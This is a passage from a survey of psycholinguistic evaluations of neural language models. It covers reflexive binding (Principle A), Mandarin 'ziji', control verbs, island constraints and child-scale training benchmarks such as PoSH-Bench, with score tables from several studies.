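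Hu and colleagues tested the two LSTMs, Transformer-XL and BERT with both the old and the new nouns. Two small models, which did not have the professions in their vocabularies, took only the tests with new nouns. A 5-gram model scored exactly 33% throughout. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Construction | Nouns | BERT | Transformer-XL | Google LSTM | Wikipedia LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentential complement | Professions | 95 | 91 | 96 | 100 |
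| Sentential complement | "Mother", "girl" etc. | 98 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| Prepositional phrase | "Mother", "girl" etc. | 99 | 71 | 69 | 75 |
| Relative clause | Professions | 76 | 74 | 41 | 70 |
| Relative clause | "Mother", "girl" etc. | 70 | 70 | 68 | 45 |

All four models were close to perfect on sentential complements. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM, which had the same design and training text as the Wikipedia LSTM, scored 86% on an easier scale. The new test design therefore detected knowledge that the old one missed, though this construction can't distinguish locality from a preference for the nearest noun.

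The results on prepositional phrases are better evidence that the models had learned something about structure. The distractor is the nearest noun in these sentences, so a model that always chose the nearest noun would score 0%. All four models scored well above 50%, and BERT made almost no mistakes. But the first noun is always correct in this construction, so these results need to be read together with those on sentential complements, where always choosing the first noun fails.

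The results for relative clauses are much less stable. The Wikipedia LSTM fell from 70% with professions to 45% with the new nouns, while the Google LSTM rose from 41% to 68%. The 95% confidence intervals are about seven points either side, so these changes are too large to be noise. If stereotypes had been the main cause of the failures, both models should have improved. The new sentences also had different verbs, so the nouns may not be responsible for the whole change.

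The Google LSTM's 41% with professions matches Futrell and colleagues' finding that, in the same model, the illicit noun had as much effect as the true antecedent. With "mother" and "girl", the model distinguished the two positions at least some of the time. The 2018 result was therefore accurate for the kind of noun tested, but not for the model in general.

Hu and colleagues describe the Wikipedia LSTM's rise from 55% in Marvin and Linzen's test to 70% in their own as a considerable improvement, although they note that the metrics aren't strictly comparable. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the 55% becomes 10% and the 70% becomes 55%. With the new nouns, the model's 45% covers only about 18% of that distance, close to the original 10%.

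They suggest that distance explains the difference between constructions. In the relative-clause construction, the distractor is closer to the reflexive than the licensing noun is, and a general preference for nearby nouns may hide what the model has learned about structure. They also caution that even when the models succeed, they may be using properties of the text other than locality and c-command.

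The gender effect also persisted in some cases. In sentential complements with professions, a mismatched distractor such as "senators" raised the surprisal of "herself" significantly more than that of "himself" or "themselves". Hu and colleagues think this is because "senators" matches "himself" in stereotypical gender but not number, and matches "herself" in neither. With the new nouns, the difference between "himself" and "herself" was significant only in the two small models, whose training data contained "herself" only 12 times.

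### Training on parse trees

If the trouble is a preference for nearby nouns, training a model on sentence structure might help. The two small models in Hu and colleagues' study let them test this. Both learned from the same 950,000 words of news. One was an ordinary LSTM, which saw only the words. The other was a recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, a model that builds a syntax tree as it predicts the words, and it learned from the same sentences with complete trees drawn by linguists. Their scores, in per cent, were:

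| Construction | Small LSTM | RNNG |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential complement | 82 | 88 |
| Prepositional phrase | 43 | 62 |
| Relative clause | 16 | 24 |

The trees clearly helped with prepositional phrases, where the confidence intervals don't overlap. The other two differences are small. Both models scored below chance on relative clauses, which is what a preference for the nearest noun would produce, so the trees did not remove that preference. Both models did surprisingly well on sentential complements, given how few reflexives the training text contained.

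A larger comparison gives a different picture. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation*, repeated Marvin and Linzen's tests with the original pairs and the original scoring. They trained an LSTM of the same size on the same Wikipedia text but tuned its training more carefully. They also trained an RNNG and a smaller LSTM on about a fifth of the text, with trees from an automatic parser for the RNNG. Each figure is the average of ten training runs, in per cent:

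| Construction | Marvin and Linzen's LSTM | Tuned LSTM | Small LSTM | RNNG | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 83 | 91 | 93 | 83 | 96 |
| In a sentential complement | 86 | 81 | 77 | 46 | 91 |
| Across a relative clause | 55 | 64 | 63 | 82 | 87 |

On reflexives, the trees helped most with relative clauses, raising the score from 63% to 82%, but in sentential complements the score fell to 46%. The same RNNG averaged 95% on subject-verb agreement, against 77% for the small LSTM, so it was good at finding subjects. Yet it scored lower than the LSTM on reflexives overall, at 70% against 78%. Kuncoro and colleagues do not explain the drop in sentential complements. They compared different pronouns after the same context, so the score depends on both the model's grasp of structure and its preferences among pronouns, and it doesn't show which one caused the drop.

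The two studies disagree about where trees help, but they also differ in scoring, test words and amount of training text. Neither supports the claim that a model with syntactic training learns Principle A as a whole. Better training alone raised the tuned LSTM's score on relative clauses from 55% to 64%, so some of the 2018 failure was specific to one model.

### The failure that remains

The 2018 conclusion that LSTMs fail to learn the conditions on reflexives was too strong. The evidence supports only the narrower claims that LSTMs don't reliably ignore a distractor in a relative clause and that they handle "herself" worse than the other reflexives.

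Larger models and more text did not remove the problem with relative clauses. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) trained 125 LSTMs with five network sizes, from 100 to 1,600 units per layer, and five amounts of text, from 2 to 80 million words. Under the two-way scoring, accuracy on reflexives across a relative clause stayed between 61% and 76% at every network size and amount of text. This is strong evidence about LSTMs in that range, since agreement in several other constructions did improve with more text. It is not evidence about models trained on billions of words.

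Correcting LSTMs directly during training helps more, as Noji and Takamura (2020) found in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*. Whenever a Wikipedia training sentence contained a reflexive, they swapped "themselves" for "himself" or "herself", or the reverse, and penalized the model unless the correct word was more probable by a set margin. They did the same for verbs. The models became nearly perfect on most of the constructions the corrections covered, but agreement across an object relative clause, as in "The author that the guards like laughs", stayed difficult. It remained harder than agreement across a subject relative clause even after Noji and Takamura multiplied the number of sentences with object relative clauses by eight. Marvin and Linzen's reflexive pairs use the same kind of clause, so their test happened to rely on a structure that LSTMs find hard for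 any kind of agreement.

Later tests compared the same reflexive in different sentences and still found weakness. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues included six sets of reflexive items in their 2020 collection. A model passed an item only if it gave "herself" a higher probability after "The author next to the senators hurt" than after "The authors next to the senator hurt", and also got the matching comparison for "themselves" right. Guessing gives 25%, and a model that counts matching nouns does no better. The collection grouped these items with negative polarity items like "ever". On that group, the Google and Wikipedia LSTMs and most of the models the team trained did particularly badly, while GPT-2 and its larger version did best.

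One suggested explanation is that both kinds of item are hard because the later word is optional. This is a plausible reason for the contrast with filler-gap dependencies, but we can't tell from the combined score how much of the weakness came from reflexives.

Models have trouble with "herself" even when the noun isn't stereotyped. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (Wilcox, Vani and Levy, 2021) tested GPT-2, the two LSTMs and an RNNG on sentences like "The queen that the knights distrust saw herself in the mirror". The models did about equally well on singular and plural reflexives with "duke" and "himself", but much worse on the singular with "queen" and "herself". A queen is female by definition, so a stereotype can't be the cause. The rarity of "herself" in the training text is a likelier one.

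In the same study, Wilcox and colleagues also measured how long people took to pick the right next word in each sentence, and counted an item as a success if they were faster when the reflexive was grammatical. On three of the four reflexive tests, people were at or below chance. They had trouble mainly when the antecedent was singular, whether masculine or feminine. In Marvin and Linzen's experiment, people had scored 87% on reflexives across a relative clause, but they could see both sentences at once and were told to aim for accuracy, not speed. A model that predicts one word at a time cannot look back, so the reading times are arguably the closer comparison. By that measure, the gap between people and models on these sentences is much smaller than it looked in 2018.

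## Other tests of anaphora

In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) ran Marvin and Linzen's reflexive pairs on BERT, the transformer that fills in a missing word. Goldberg hid the reflexive, gave BERT the rest of the sentence, and counted a pair as correct if BERT scored the right pronoun above the wrong one. These are the results for two sizes of BERT, in per cent, next to those from 2018:

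| Construction | LSTM | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 83 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| In a sentential complement | 86 | 89 | 86 | 91 |
| Across a relative clause | 55 | 80 | 76 | 87 |

The main difference is in relative clauses, where a model that scores 80% must often link the reflexive to the main subject rather than the nearer noun.

Goldberg warns that BERT's scores aren't directly comparable with the LSTM's. BERT also sees the words after the blank, which can help a lot with verbs, but in Marvin and Linzen's reflexive examples the reflexive is the last word, so there is almost nothing to its right. Goldberg also dropped verb-test items with words missing from BERT's vocabulary, but kept all 26,040 reflexive pairs. The training text is a more serious problem, because BERT learned from a larger collection of Wikipedia articles and books, so we can't tell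 from the scores whether its design or its training text made the difference.

*Open Sesame* (2019) reached a less favourable conclusion by looking at BERT's attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. The reflexive's attention was more spread out with two distractor nouns than with one. If BERT followed the grammar perfectly, an extra noun inside a relative clause shouldn't affect which noun the reflexive attends to. The two results are compatible, because a model can attend to a noun without that noun determining its prediction.

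### BLiMP's nine sets

Warstadt and colleagues give these scores, in per cent, for BLiMP's sets on reflexive agreement and Principle A:

| Set | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender agreement | Katherine can't help herself/\*himself | 44 | 88 | 99 | 96 |
| Number agreement | Many teenagers were helping themselves/\*herself | 52 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| C-command | A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves/\*herself | 58 | 59 | 100 | 86 |
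| Case 1 | Tara thinks that she/\*herself sounded like Wayne | 100 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Case 2 | Stacy imagines herself praising/\*praises this actress | 49 | 87 | 73 | 96 |
| Domain 1 | Carlos said that Lori helped him/\*himself | 95 | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| Domain 2 | Mark imagines Erin might admire herself/\*himself | 56 | 68 | 73 | 75 |
| Domain 3 | Nancy could say every guy hides himself / \*Every guy could say Nancy hides himself | 52 | 55 | 82 | 83 |
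| Reconstruction | It's herself who Karen criticized / \*It's herself who criticized Karen | 40 | 46 | 37 | 78 |

The agreement examples have only one noun before the reflexive, so a model can pass by representing whether that noun is plural, or whether "Katherine" is usually a woman's name, without representing sentence structure. Models learned this quickly. When Warstadt and colleagues retrained the LSTM on different amounts of text, each doubling of the text added about 6 percentage points on agreement between a reflexive and its antecedent, compared with about 0.4 on islands. On BLiMP, this part of anaphora is among the easiest phenomena for the models, and islands are the hardest.

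The c-command set also requires a model to find the subject of "healed" and ignore Alice, who is nearer. The LSTM scored 59%, close to the 55% that Marvin and Linzen's LSTM scored across relative clauses, while GPT-2 was right on essentially every pair.

As in Hu and colleagues' tests, a model that always chose the first noun or always chose the nearest one couldn't pass both the c-command set and domain 2, where "herself" has to refer to Erin, not Mark. To pass both, a model has to represent which clause the reflexive is in and which noun is that clause's subject. GPT-2 scored 73% on domain 2 and 82% on domain 3, about the same as people, so neither rule can explain its results.

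The reconstruction set combines anaphora with a filler-gap dependency. In "It's herself who Karen criticized ____", "herself" comes before Karen, and Karen doesn't c-command it. The sentence is still acceptable because listeners interpret "herself" in the position of the gap, as the object of "criticized", which Karen does c-command. In "It's herself who ____ criticized Karen", the gap is the subject, so Karen can't be the antecedent. To follow the grammar, a model has to connect the filler to its gap and then apply Principle A at the gap. All the models in the table scored below 50%.

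### Word frequency and word pairs

A model can pass some of these sets without doing any of this. In one set, the correct sentence is "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne", and the incorrect one has "herself" in place of "she". The 5-gram model scored 100% on this set because "that she" is much more common than "that herself". It also scored 95% on domain 1, where the correct ending is "him" and the incorrect one "himself", because ordinary pronouns are far more common than reflexives. High scores on these two sets are therefore almost no evidence that a model has learned Principle A.

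Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for shortcuts like these throughout BLiMP. They trained OPT, a transformer design from Meta, on 100 million words chosen to be closer to a child's input than ordinary training text. Using copies of the model saved during training, they compared the perplexities of the good and bad sentences in each set. The good sentences had lower perplexity from early on in 34 of the 67 sets, and only later in training in another 9. In the remaining 24, the bad sentences had lower perplexity early on and, in all but one set, still did at the end.

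Manna and colleagues propose that a model first learns roughly which word tends to follow which. If these word pairs favour the ungrammatical sentence, the model picks up the wrong preference early, and later evidence is too weak to reverse it.

For the reflexive sets, the results were mixed:

- OPT favoured the correct sentences early in both case sets and in domain 2. Manna and colleagues think local word patterns explain all three. In domain 2, for example, "Erin" and "herself" are only a few words apart.
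- It favoured the correct sentences late in both agreement sets.
- It favoured the incorrect sentences in the c-command, domain 1, domain 3 and reconstruction sets, though only mildly in the c-command set.

Their explanation for reconstruction is convincing. "Who" introduces a subject relative clause ("who criticized Karen") more often than an object relative clause ("who Karen criticized"), so the word pairs favour the ungrammatical sentence. A model could have the right preference about "herself" and still fail because the rest of the grammatical sentence is less common. The two-by-two design from the filler-gap experiments would be a fairer test, since it adds a control that BLiMP lacks. Researchers could compare the same two clauses after "It's herself" and after an ordinary name, as in "It's Susan", to see whether "herself" makes the object relative more likely compared with the subject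 relative.

Local patterns explain the successes less well. The 5-gram model scored only 49% on case 2 and 56% on domain 2, so counts of particular word sequences aren't enough. A model would at least have to group words into classes, so that it treats "herself praising" like other reflexives followed by an "-ing" form.

Manna and colleagues judged 44 sets clear enough to test their hypothesis, and it failed on only two, both about Principle A. One was domain 1, where frequency should have helped OPT. The other was domain 3, where the two sentences contain exactly the same words and OPT seemed to link the reflexive to the subject of the main clause, which would be a real locality error.

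The evidence has two weaknesses, however. Manna and colleagues judged the word pairs by hand, using corpus counts for some examples, and hadn't yet trained a word-pair model to check. They also classified each set by comparing the total perplexity of its good sentences with that of its bad ones. A sentence averaging 12 bits per word has a perplexity of 4,096 and one averaging 8 bits has 256, so a few odd sentences can outweigh many ordinary ones. A set could therefore count as a failure even if the model was right on most of its sentence pairs.

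### Explaining the rule in a prompt

In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested chat models on BLiMP by showing them both sentences of a pair and asking which was more acceptable, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They used 50 pairs from each set and ran each pair three times with the order varied. On the reconstruction set, GPT-3.5 scored 43.3% and GPT-4o 63.3%, but GPT-4o scored 99.3%, 94.0% and 81.3% on the three domain sets.

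They then tried what they call grammar prompting. A strong model first wrote an explanation of the rule for a beginner, in about 250 words. The researchers put this explanation in front of the question, either alone or with an instruction to reason step by step. They ran this only on sets that GPT-4o had found hard, which for Principle A were domain 3 and reconstruction. The average scores on those two sets, in per cent, with explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were:

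| Model | Question only | Reasoning | Explanation | Explanation and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 57.3 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.7 | 63.7 | 64.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 90.0 | 80.3 | 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.7 | 91.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

All four models date from 2024. GPT-4o gained more from reasoning alone than from the explanation alone, so it could evidently work out much of the answer without being told the rule. In a separate comparison, the relevance of the explanation made little difference. GPT-4o scored 78.0% with an explanation of a relevant construction and 74.8% with an explanation of an irrelevant one, and GPT-3.5 did no better with the relevant one.

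To pass with an explanation, a model has to understand a stated rule and identify the parts of the sentence it applies to, which is a different ability from using the rule when predicting words. The model that wrote the explanation also saw sample pairs from the same set, so it could have tailored its text to the test. The 97.7% result is good evidence that GPT-4o can analyse these sentences with help, but little evidence of what it learned from ordinary text.

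### Silent subjects

In the sentences so far, a reflexive's antecedent is the subject of its own clause or at least a noun phrase nearby. Sometimes that subject is silent:

- The girl persuaded the boys to defend themselves.
- The girl promised the boys to defend herself.

"Defend" has no visible subject in either sentence. Listeners understand that the boys will do the defending with "persuade" (object control) and that the girl will with "promise" (subject control). The sentences have the same word order and the infinitive doesn't agree with anything, so a model has to represent which kind of control the verb takes, use that to identify the silent subject, and make the reflexive agree with it.

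Lee and Schuster tested GPT-2 on control sentences with reflexives in 2022. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), GPT-2 was at chance on subject control when another noun came between the controller and the reflexive, because it tended to make the reflexive agree with the nearest noun instead. It was nearly perfect on object control and when no noun intervened.

Success on object control is weak evidence because a model can get the right answer by choosing the nearest noun. Most English verbs with an object and an infinitive also work like "persuade", so a model that had learned only the common pattern would make the same mistake with "promise". *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (Yang, 2025) reports that de Dios-Flores and colleagues (2023) found similar errors in Spanish and Galician when the antecedent was far away.

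### Ordinary pronouns

Ordinary pronouns such as "him" follow nearly the opposite rule to reflexives. Under Principle B, a pronoun can't have a c-commanding antecedent in its local clause. In "Carlos said that Bill helped him", "him" can refer to Carlos or to someone else, but not to Bill.

Principle B is hard to test with minimal pairs because "Bill helped him" is ungrammatical only if "him" refers to Bill, and the words alone don't show who "him" refers to. Warstadt and colleagues left Principle B out of BLiMP for this reason. The domain 1 pair with "Lori helped him" comes close to testing it, but the ungrammatical sentence in that pair breaks the rule for reflexives.

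One solution is to vary the nouns and measure the surprisal of the pronoun. If a model follows Principle B, changing the main subject from a woman to a man may make "him" more predictable. Changing the local subject in the same way shouldn't, because that noun can't be the antecedent. To show this pattern, a model would have to represent which nouns the pronoun can refer to, not just which nouns it matches in gender. In a 2022 study of how Principle B affects word-by-word processing, Davis reported mismatches between neural models and people.

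### The Mandarin reflexive "ziji"

Principle A describes English reflexives, but the Mandarin reflexive "ziji" ("self") can have an antecedent outside its own clause. "Jack zhidao Mary xiangxin ziji" can mean either that Jack knew Mary trusted herself or that Jack knew Mary trusted him. "Ziji" doesn't mark gender or number, so changing a noun doesn't produce an agreement error.

Yang got around this by adding a clause that makes the interpretation explicit. In English, the two versions are roughly:

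- If Jack knew that Mary trusted ziji, then Mary trusted herself.
- If Jack knew that Mary trusted ziji, then Mary trusted him.

The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's interpretation. Yang used 240 constructed sentences, 40 of which were ambiguous like this one. The other 200 had only one correct interpretation, for reasons that require a model to represent different things. A first-person subject in the lower clause blocks a more distant antecedent. The antecedent has to be animate, and it has to be a subject or part of one. Some verbs describe things people do to themselves ("reflect on"), while others describe things they do to someone else ("flatter").

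Yang also collected 320 natural sentences, mostly from literature, and used a different comparison for them, replacing "ziji" with a form like "herself" or "himself". Yang tested 21 models, which included fill-in-the-blank models, left-to-right models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. (The last two answered questions, because Yang couldn't get their perplexities.) For comparison, 24 native speakers filled in blanks to show whom "ziji" referred to. The scores, in per cent, were:

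| Example, with "ziji" left in | Antecedent | Humans, constructed | Model average, constructed | Model average, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack knew that I trusted ziji | I | 92.5 | 41.3 | 65.5 |
| Jack said that this book deceived ziji | Jack | 100.0 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Jack told her ziji's grade | Jack | 87.5 | 50.5 | 69.6 |
| Jack said that Mary reflected on ziji | Mary | 100.0 | 40.2 | 65.0 |
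| Jack said that Mary flattered ziji | Jack | 97.5 | 70.5 | 74.8 |

The best model on the constructed sentences, a Chinese version of BERT, averaged 71.5%, compared with 95.5% for people.

The averages for the two kinds of verb hide opposite biases. Another Chinese BERT scored 5% on verbs like "reflect on" and 100% on verbs like "flatter", while the largest Chinese GPT-2 scored 100% and 0%. Regardless of the verb's meaning, the BERT nearly always chose the distant noun and the GPT-2 the near one. Most fill-in-the-blank models preferred the distant noun and most GPT-style models the near one, so a bias towards the nearest noun isn't universal.

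The blocking result needs the ambiguous sentences as a baseline, because a model that always chooses the near noun passes even if the first person has no effect on its choice. People chose the near noun 17.5% of the time when both readings were possible and 92.5% of the time when the lower clause contained "I". Among the models, only CPM-Generate, a left-to-right model with 2.6 billion parameters, made a comparably clear shift, from 50% to 100%. Most of the others shifted slightly or not at all.

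The models did use animacy. When Yang swapped the nouns so that the near one was animate and the distant one inanimate, the models that had done well before mostly still did. A model with a fixed preference for either position would have failed one of the two versions. Yang suggests that text gives clearer clues about whether a noun is animate than about whether a verb describes something people do to themselves.

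All the model averages were higher on the natural sentences, although these were longer and had more distractors. GPT-4o rose from 68.5% to 99%, matching the native speakers. Yang advises caution because GPT-4o may have seen some of these sentences in training and its answers depended on the order of the two options.

The added clause may also have biased the results, because its Mandarin word for "herself", "ta-ziji", repeats the "ziji" that has just appeared. A model that assigns higher probability to repeated words would favor the local reading for that reason alone, which could explain part of the GPT-style models' preference for it.

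## Learning both dependencies from as much text as a child hears

Children learn to use reflexives and fillers from far less language than GPT-2 or GPT-3 learned from, and linguists have long disagreed about how. According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which goes back to Noam Chomsky's early work, children must start with biases specific to language, because what they hear is too sparse to determine the rules. Language models have no such biases built in, so training one on only as much text as a child hears is a way to test the argument.

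### The argument and its premises

Wilcox and colleagues set the argument out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Children learn their language either with a general-purpose learning method or with one that has strong biases specific to language.
2. The sentences they hear are compatible with infinitely many sets of rules.
3. Children nevertheless consistently arrive at the actual rules of their language.
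4. No general-purpose method favours the actual rules over the others.
5. So children learn with strong biases specific to language.

Reflexives show why the second premise is plausible. "The girl hurt herself" fits Principle A, but it also fits a rule that picks the nearest noun, the first noun, or any female noun. Only a sentence with more than one candidate antecedent can separate these rules. In "People like her don't often get themselves murdered", for example, the nearest candidate, "her", is the wrong one. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* reports that 0.067% of sentences in a collection of child-oriented text, or about one in 1,500, contain a reflexive with at least two nouns or pronouns before it. Many of those sentences would also fit the wrong rules.

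Sentences like the one about murder are direct evidence for Principle A, because they follow the rule and count against rival rules. Indirect evidence consists of sentences that show a related pattern, from which a learner might work out the rule. For instance, verb agreement could teach a learner to find the subject of a clause, which would help with reflexives.

Both of these are positive evidence, meaning examples of what speakers say. Islands are hard to learn because children lack negative evidence, meaning information about what is ungrammatical. Parents don't tell children that "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is a bad sentence. A child who never hears such a sentence can't tell from that alone whether English forbids it or nobody has had a reason to say it.

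### What success with billions of words leaves open

Wilcox and colleagues used their results to argue against the fourth premise, that no general-purpose method is enough. A single counterexample would refute it. They argue that LSTMs and transformers are general-purpose because engineers have also used such networks on handwriting and stock prices, and because the networks' internal numbers start out random. Across seven islands and four neural models, 24 of the 28 tests showed a significant island effect. They conclude that the argument fails for islands, though they don't claim that children learn the way the models do.

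The argument requires only that no general-purpose method could find the rules *from what a child hears*. A model trained on billions of words may have seen evidence that no four-year-old has, so its success may not refute the argument. If children hear about 30,000 words a day, as is commonly assumed, the Wikipedia LSTM was trained on about eight years' worth of words, the Google LSTM on about 80 years' worth, and GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes' worth.

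Wilcox and colleagues reply that quantity made little difference, because their smallest model did about as well as GPT-3. That is roughly true, although the Wikipedia LSTM passed the tests for five of the seven islands and GPT-3 passed all of them. But eight years of experience is still a lot, given that children are sensitive to some islands by age three. Wikipedia text is also not much like the speech toddlers hear.

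### PoSH-Bench

*A Unified Assessment* was an attempt to close this gap. It introduced PoSH-Bench, a set of training texts and tests for four phenomena that linguists have used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments:

- **Islands**, with separate sets for adjuncts, wh-islands and complex noun phrases.
- **Binding**, which here means Principle A, with one set for locality and one for c-command.
- **Yes/no questions.** "The boy who is singing can dance" becomes "Can the boy who is singing dance?", so the word that moves to the front is the main clause's "can" and not the first auxiliary, "is".
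- **"Wanna".** "Who do you wanna kiss?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

There are nine sets of 500 minimal pairs. A model passes a pair if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity.

Estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five range from about 6 to 60 million. The researchers therefore built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters transcribed speech (talk to children, film subtitles, ordinary conversation) and the rest simple written text. They added a mostly written corpus of 100 million words to represent early adolescence. For comparison, they also trained models on Wikipedia corpora of the same sizes.

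They made two versions of each corpus of up to 50 million words, one with direct evidence for yes/no questions and binding and one without it. They left the 100-million-word corpus unfiltered. For binding, the filter removed every sentence in which two or more nouns or pronouns came before a reflexive. This filter was deliberately crude, and a check of 1,000 remaining sentences with reflexives found six that it should have removed. Islands needed no filter because the missing evidence is negative: ordinary text doesn't tell a learner which sentences are ungrammatical.

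The researchers trained transformers of the GPT-2 design and LSTMs, each from three random starting points, and a 5-gram model as a baseline. These are the transformers' average scores on islands and binding, in per cent. The first three columns are for the filtered corpora:

| Set | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M, unfiltered | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Islands, all** | 68 | 72 | 72 | 82 | 95 |
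| Adjunct | 74 | 86 | 91 | 94 | 97 |
| Wh-island | 94 | 87 | 84 | 85 | 93 |
| Complex noun phrase | 37 | 44 | 42 | 65 | 95 |
| **Binding, all** | 53 | 58 | 65 | 73 | 78 |
| Locality | 61 | 72 | 80 | 91 | 96 |
| C-command | 45 | 44 | 50 | 55 | 59 |

Models average higher scores on islands than on binding at every size, much as they did better on filler-gap dependencies than on reflexives in 2018. That lead looks less impressive when the sets are considered separately.

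The 5-gram model can't connect a filler to a distant gap, yet it scored 75–77% on wh-islands and 72–83% on adjuncts when trained on the same child-oriented corpora, so those pairs must contain a local cue. A typical wh-island pair compares "What did the girl see that he likes?" with the same sentence using "whether" instead of "that", and "see that" is probably just a more common phrase than "see whether". On complex noun phrases the 5-gram model scored 25–36%, so there the local cues favour the ungrammatical sentence, and a good score is stronger evidence that a model has learned the dependency. The transformers scored below 50% on this set until they were trained on 100 million words.

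Binding has the opposite problem, because its average includes a near-complete failure on c-command. In a typical locality pair, such as "The girl said that the boy likes himself/\*herself", the correct antecedent is the nearest noun. The c-command set mixes sentences where this is also true, such as "The boy said that John's sister likes herself", with sentences where it is not, such as "The girl said that the boy who saw the woman likes himself". If the set contains about equal numbers of each, a model that always made the reflexive agree with the nearest noun would score about 50% on c-command and very well on locality. At 100 million words, the transformers score close to that, with 55% on c-command and 91% on locality. They may have learned little about binding beyond agreement with the nearest noun, which Marvin and Linzen also found in their LSTM.

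GPT-2's 59% on c-command is surprising, since it was right on essentially every c-command pair in BLiMP. The reflexives in the BLiMP example differ in number, with one distractor, whereas those in these pairs differ in gender, with two distractors that both match the wrong reflexive. So some of the difficulty may come from this test rather than from c-command.

The test sentences are sound, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine sets, with 99.4% on c-command and 100% on locality. The researchers asked it which sentence was grammatical instead of comparing probabilities, and it learned from vastly more text than any child hears, so its scores help check the test but are not evidence about child-scale learning.

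The other two phenomena were yes/no questions, where the transformers stayed near chance (56% at 10 million words and 52% at 100 million), and "wanna", where their score rose from 78% to 92%. GPT-2 scored only 44% on "wanna", probably because the word hardly occurs in written text.

### Does direct evidence matter?

Removing the direct evidence for binding, the rare sentences with several candidate antecedents, made almost no difference. With 50 million words, the transformers scored 65% on binding without these sentences and 62% with them. This counts somewhat against the idea that children need such sentences but don't hear enough of them. But the same result would be expected if the models had learned only to agree with the nearest noun, since they could learn that rule without these sentences.

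In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the indirect evidence that models learn from. They trained five transformers on about 2.4 million sentences of Wikipedia and used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's preferences would change if one training sentence were given more weight. For each of 15 phenomena in BLiMP, including c-command, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, and retrained the model. For every phenomenon and in every model, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points.

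The influential sentences often shared part of the relevant structure. They met the conditions of the direct-evidence filters, in whole or in part, at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Indirect evidence therefore accounts for much of the learning, at least in a network trained on 40 passes through Wikipedia. This result does not establish whether speech to children contains enough indirect evidence.

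### Three added biases

If small models learn less efficiently than children, perhaps they lack some useful bias. The PoSH-Bench researchers tried three, each with a small transformer and 10 million words:

- **Practice with brackets.** Before it saw any English, the model trained on an artificial language of several kinds of bracket, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one later. This is a weak push towards expecting nested structure.
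- **Syntax trees.** An automatic parser analysed the training text, and training pushed the model's attention to follow distances in the resulting trees. This is the strongest of the three, and plainly specific to language.
- **A short memory that grows.** The model paid a penalty for attending to distant words, which faded as training went on. This imitates the limited working memory of young children, which some psychologists think helps them by keeping their attention on nearby words.

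The memory penalty on a word *d* positions back is *d* × 0.6ᵗ, where *t* counts passes through the training text. For a word ten positions back, the penalty falls from 6 at *t* = 1 to 0.06 at *t* = 10, when it has little effect.

The syntax trees gave the best overall scores on BLiMP and two similar benchmarks, followed by the growing memory. On PoSH-Bench the differences were much smaller and less consistent. The trees helped with binding and yes/no questions but not with islands, where combining the brackets and the growing memory helped most.

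The researchers suggest that these phenomena may need several biases at once, or that other versions of the same biases would work better. Trees might also help one dependency and not the other for a simpler reason. C-command is a relation in a tree, so a model with good trees has most of what it needs for Principle A. An island constraint also specifies which parts of the tree a filler can't leave, and a model could have perfect trees without knowing that adjuncts are among them. The broad benchmarks have many test sets on things like agreement, where the main task is finding the right noun.

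### A stricter test of islands

In *Mind the Gap*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the two-by-two design, which varies whether a filler and a gap are present, instead of sentence pairs. They trained GPT-2 models on 10 million and 100 million words from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on roughly as many words as a child hears. They also tested two competition entries, ConcreteGPT, which was trained on 10 million words with concrete language first, and BabbleGPT, which was trained on 100 million words written out as speech sounds.

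Their rule asks more of a model than PoSH-Bench does. The filler and gap must first show a significant interaction in ordinary sentences, and that interaction must then be significantly smaller inside the island. Chang and colleagues also applied Ozaki and colleagues' flip criterion, which checks the two halves of the dependency separately. The results for the interaction were:

| Model | Words | Smaller in wh-islands? | Smaller in adjunct islands? |
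|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 10M | No interaction to begin with | No interaction to begin with |
| ConcreteGPT | 10M | No | No interaction to begin with |
| GPT-2 design | 100M | Only over the whole clause | No |
| BabbleGPT | 100M | No | No |
| GPT-2 itself | about 8 billion | Yes | Yes, though for adjuncts before the main clause only over the whole clause |

The 100-million-word model showed a wh-island effect by one of the two measures, although *A Unified Assessment* summarizes these results as a failure on both wh-islands and adjunct islands. The summary is accurate for adjunct islands.

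The adjunct result is hard to reconcile with the 94% on PoSH-Bench, but differences in scoring probably explain much of the conflict. A model can reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" because sentences rarely end in "after seeing", whatever it has learned about fillers. The two-by-two design subtracts that kind of effect. The same 100-million-word model passed on adjunct islands when Chang and colleagues used a looser test, which required only that ungrammatical sentences be more surprising on average. They also had only 20 items per construction, so a weak island effect could easily have fallen short of significance.

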